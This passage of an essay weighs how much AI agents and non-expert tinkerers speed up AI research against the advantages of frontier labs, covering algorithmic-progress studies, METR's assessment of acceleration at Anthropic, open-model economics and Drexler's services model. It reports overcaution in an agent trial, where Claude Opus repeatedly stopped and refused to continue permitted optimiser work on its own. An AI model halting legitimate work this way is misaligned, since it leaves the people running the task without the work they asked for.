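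Karpathy is one of the field's best-known experts. A beginner could run his program but would have trouble telling a real improvement from luck. If scores vary randomly between runs by more than a typical gain, a useless change can look better almost half the time. One track of the speed-training contest guards against this by requiring results to meet a statistical threshold.

Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for open AI development, set agents to work on that track, where contestants may change only the optimiser and related settings. Claude Opus repeatedly stopped and refused to continue on its own, while OpenAI's Codex never stopped but could spend hours on small variations of the same settings. Someone who understood the problem still had to notice when this happened and redirect the agents.

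Cheap automated research also helps the laboratories, probably more than it helps outsiders. The laboratories make most of the agents that run the experiments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have stronger unreleased models and estimates their advantage in computing power at roughly 10,000 times.

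### What large computing budgets add

Most public experiments use small models, where the most valuable methods may show little benefit. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better methods made pretraining about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and found little sign that the gains depended on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small models with and without the main improvements. Together the improvements gave only a 7.9-fold efficiency gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76-fold.

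Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the missing progress to methods whose advantage grows with computing power. The main one is the transformer, the design behind current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a low standard of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to 2023 training budgets gives an early transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text gave a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale, and everything else gave 2.6-fold.

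These gains multiply, so logarithms show the share of each. The transformer and the better balance together account for a 1,309-fold gain out of 3,360-fold:

log(1,309) / log(3,360) = 88%

At 10¹⁶ operations, which cost about 2 cents on an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed, methods may have improved only about 20-fold over the decade. The study's comparison figure for hardware is a 32-fold improvement over ten years. Someone training tiny models from scratch has therefore gained less from a decade of research than a large developer has. They may also miss the next important method, because a method that greatly improves large models could be useless or even harmful in small ones, and would then fail in a contest that uses a 124-million-weight model.

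However, the study doesn't rule out important work by outsiders. Its tests used models with at most 29 million weights, so the large numbers depend on extrapolating far beyond that size. The tests only cover methods up to 2023 and leave out reinforcement learning, scaffolds and most of post-training, which are the areas where people who customise models work. The optimisers that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave about the same benefit at every model size, so they are a sensible target for a small contest.

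For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues use a computing budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, the level for notable models of that year, not the very largest. At the same speed and $3 per processor-hour, a training run of that size would cost about $27,000 today. A university group or small company could pay for one such run, but probably not for the dozens of failed runs that usually come before a success.

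*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past methods have favoured large budgets and expresses an extreme version as a formula. If A is the quality of the available algorithms, T is training compute and C is capability, then:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose a hobbyist has T = 10 and a laboratory has T = 1,000. When A rises from 10 to 1,000, the hobbyist's result stays at 100, while the laboratory's rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000. But the same paper suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large budgets because their employers were increasing budgets. If more people looked for methods that help small models, they might find them. We can't tell from the historical record, since few well-funded groups have tried.

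### Faster research inside Anthropic

Research at AI laboratories has sped up, at least at Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside study of this speed-up. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years to October 2025.

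METR tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the central estimate. AI may also speed up well-specified tasks the most.

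Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as the product of training compute and better methods. If each used to contribute half of the growth, and compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments is fixed, a threefold gain requires 3² = 9 times the labour. Cotra settles on roughly tenfold, with wide uncertainty, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

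Other evidence suggests a lower but still substantial figure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided the new code is as good as the old. This is Kwa's personal opinion, and some colleagues dispute it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. METR excluded training compute as an explanation, but experiments use compute too. Tadepalli uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

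software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and research compute both triple, progress triples, so tripling progress does not require a ninefold rise in labour. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration then falls below 50%.

In both explanations, the causes are inside the company. The formula also shows why agents may help a laboratory more than a hobbyist. Ten times the labour with the same computing power gives about 3.5 times the progress, while a company that can also buy ten times the computing power makes ten times the progress. METR did not try to measure how many of Anthropic's methods came from public work, so its estimate doesn't show that outside ideas are unimportant. But those ideas were available in earlier years too, so they could explain a doubling only if they had improved sharply.

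Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly measuring how much of the company's research is done by AI and how the company uses its computing power. Nobody publishes comparable figures for research outside the frontier labs.

### Money, data, staff and competition

People who customise models could still speed up the laboratories' progress by paying them. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an essay by Benjamin Todd, puts the growth in leading AI companies' revenue at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The companies use revenue to buy computing power, which they use to build better models. However, the figures don't separate spending on user-built agents from other spending.

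Retraining seems to bring AI companies little income. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning, which it probably wouldn't do if the service earned much, and Microsoft counted only hundreds of customers for the tuned versions of two popular models. Agents are a more plausible source of income because they process so much text. But Anthropic barred OpenClaw users from running the agent on their flat-rate subscriptions, perhaps because some were using more computing power than they paid for.

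Usage data could help developers find and fix an agent's failures, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not by default train on what business customers and software developers send through their paid interfaces, where many agents run. Ordinary chat accounts are a more likely source of training data, unless the user opts out.

In September 2025, for example, the maker of the programming tool Cursor reported that it had retrained its code-suggestion model on users' decisions to accept or reject suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. The retraining improved a narrow product used mostly by programmers, who did not have to customise anything. No comparable public result shows that data from agents built by non-experts has improved a frontier model.

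Hiring is easier to observe. OpenAI hired Jordan within months of Muon's appearance. In February 2026 it also hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, to work on personal agents. Steinberger is an experienced programmer, but he built his career on PDF software, so he counts as a non-expert in the sense used here. He contributed a product and evidence that people wanted it, though it ran on other companies' language models. Two hires are weak evidence of how much faster the laboratories moved as a result.

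Open releases have affected competition. After DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "invigorating" to have a new rival and said the company would bring forward some releases. In August OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. However, this pressure came from a well-funded company, not from hobbyists. Builders add to the pressure by making open models more useful, since a company is more likely to choose a free model if somebody has already adapted it to run on the company's computers.

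Competition from open models can also slow progress at the frontier. Todd thinks open models hold down prices, which leaves the leading companies with less money for computing power. Airbnb and DoorDash, for instance, use Chinese open-weight models for work they might otherwise have paid an American laboratory to do. Whether open models speed up or slow down the frontier therefore depends on how companies and investors respond. There are arguments but no data on the size of either effect.

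### Many services instead of one general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that general ability might come from a growing collection of AI services rather than a single general system. Each service would have a limited job, such as translating, designing a circuit or checking a proof. When a new kind of task appeared, existing services would develop a system to do it. The collection as a whole could then learn to do almost anything, though no single part would be a general agent with its own goals.

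Drexler also expected AI to speed up AI research in this way. Services would automate more and more steps of research and development, and the improved tools would make the next steps faster, without any one program rewriting itself. He thought general agents were possible, but that people could get most of the benefits without them and at less risk.

On this view, each of the thousands of tuned models would be a piece of a general system, not just a copy of what the laboratories have already achieved. Non-experts would be well placed to add pieces in fields that the laboratories neglect.

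Specialist models are only useful together if something can divide a job into parts and choose the right specialist for each. Suppose every specialist does its task correctly 95% of the time, and a coordinator picks the right specialist 80% of the time. If the wrong specialist always fails, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and a five-step job succeeds only 25% of the time. A generalist that is right on 90% of steps would complete 59% of such jobs. A coordinator good enough to close this gap would need broad knowledge, which would make it close to a generalist itself.

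Since 2019, general models have taken over many jobs that Drexler might have assigned to separate services. GPT-4 outperformed specialised models in finance and medicine without being tuned for either field. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared a version of o1, specially trained for a programming olympiad and given hand-written strategies, with o3, a later general model. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, the specialised model fell short of a medal, while o3 reached the gold standard without those strategies. In the mathematics olympiad, Google DeepMind likewise reached silver-medal standard in 2024 with two systems built for mathematics, then gold in 2025 with a version of its general Gemini model.

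Specialised models remain in use where the data are unlike text, as with AlphaFold, or where the cost of each request matters. In *PostTrainBench*, small specialised models also beat the official versions of the same models at function calling. But these models mostly lower the cost of a known task, and building a new one does not usually make the others more capable.

Drexler's account of the structure has held up better than his expectation of many separate specialists. Current agents call search engines, calculators, programming tools and other agents, and users add skills for particular jobs. But the parts that do the reasoning are often copies of the same general model with different instructions. His account of research also resembles what METR found at Anthropic, where people still direct the work and AI speeds up many parts of it. METR understood that AI working on its own could not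 yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it soon might.
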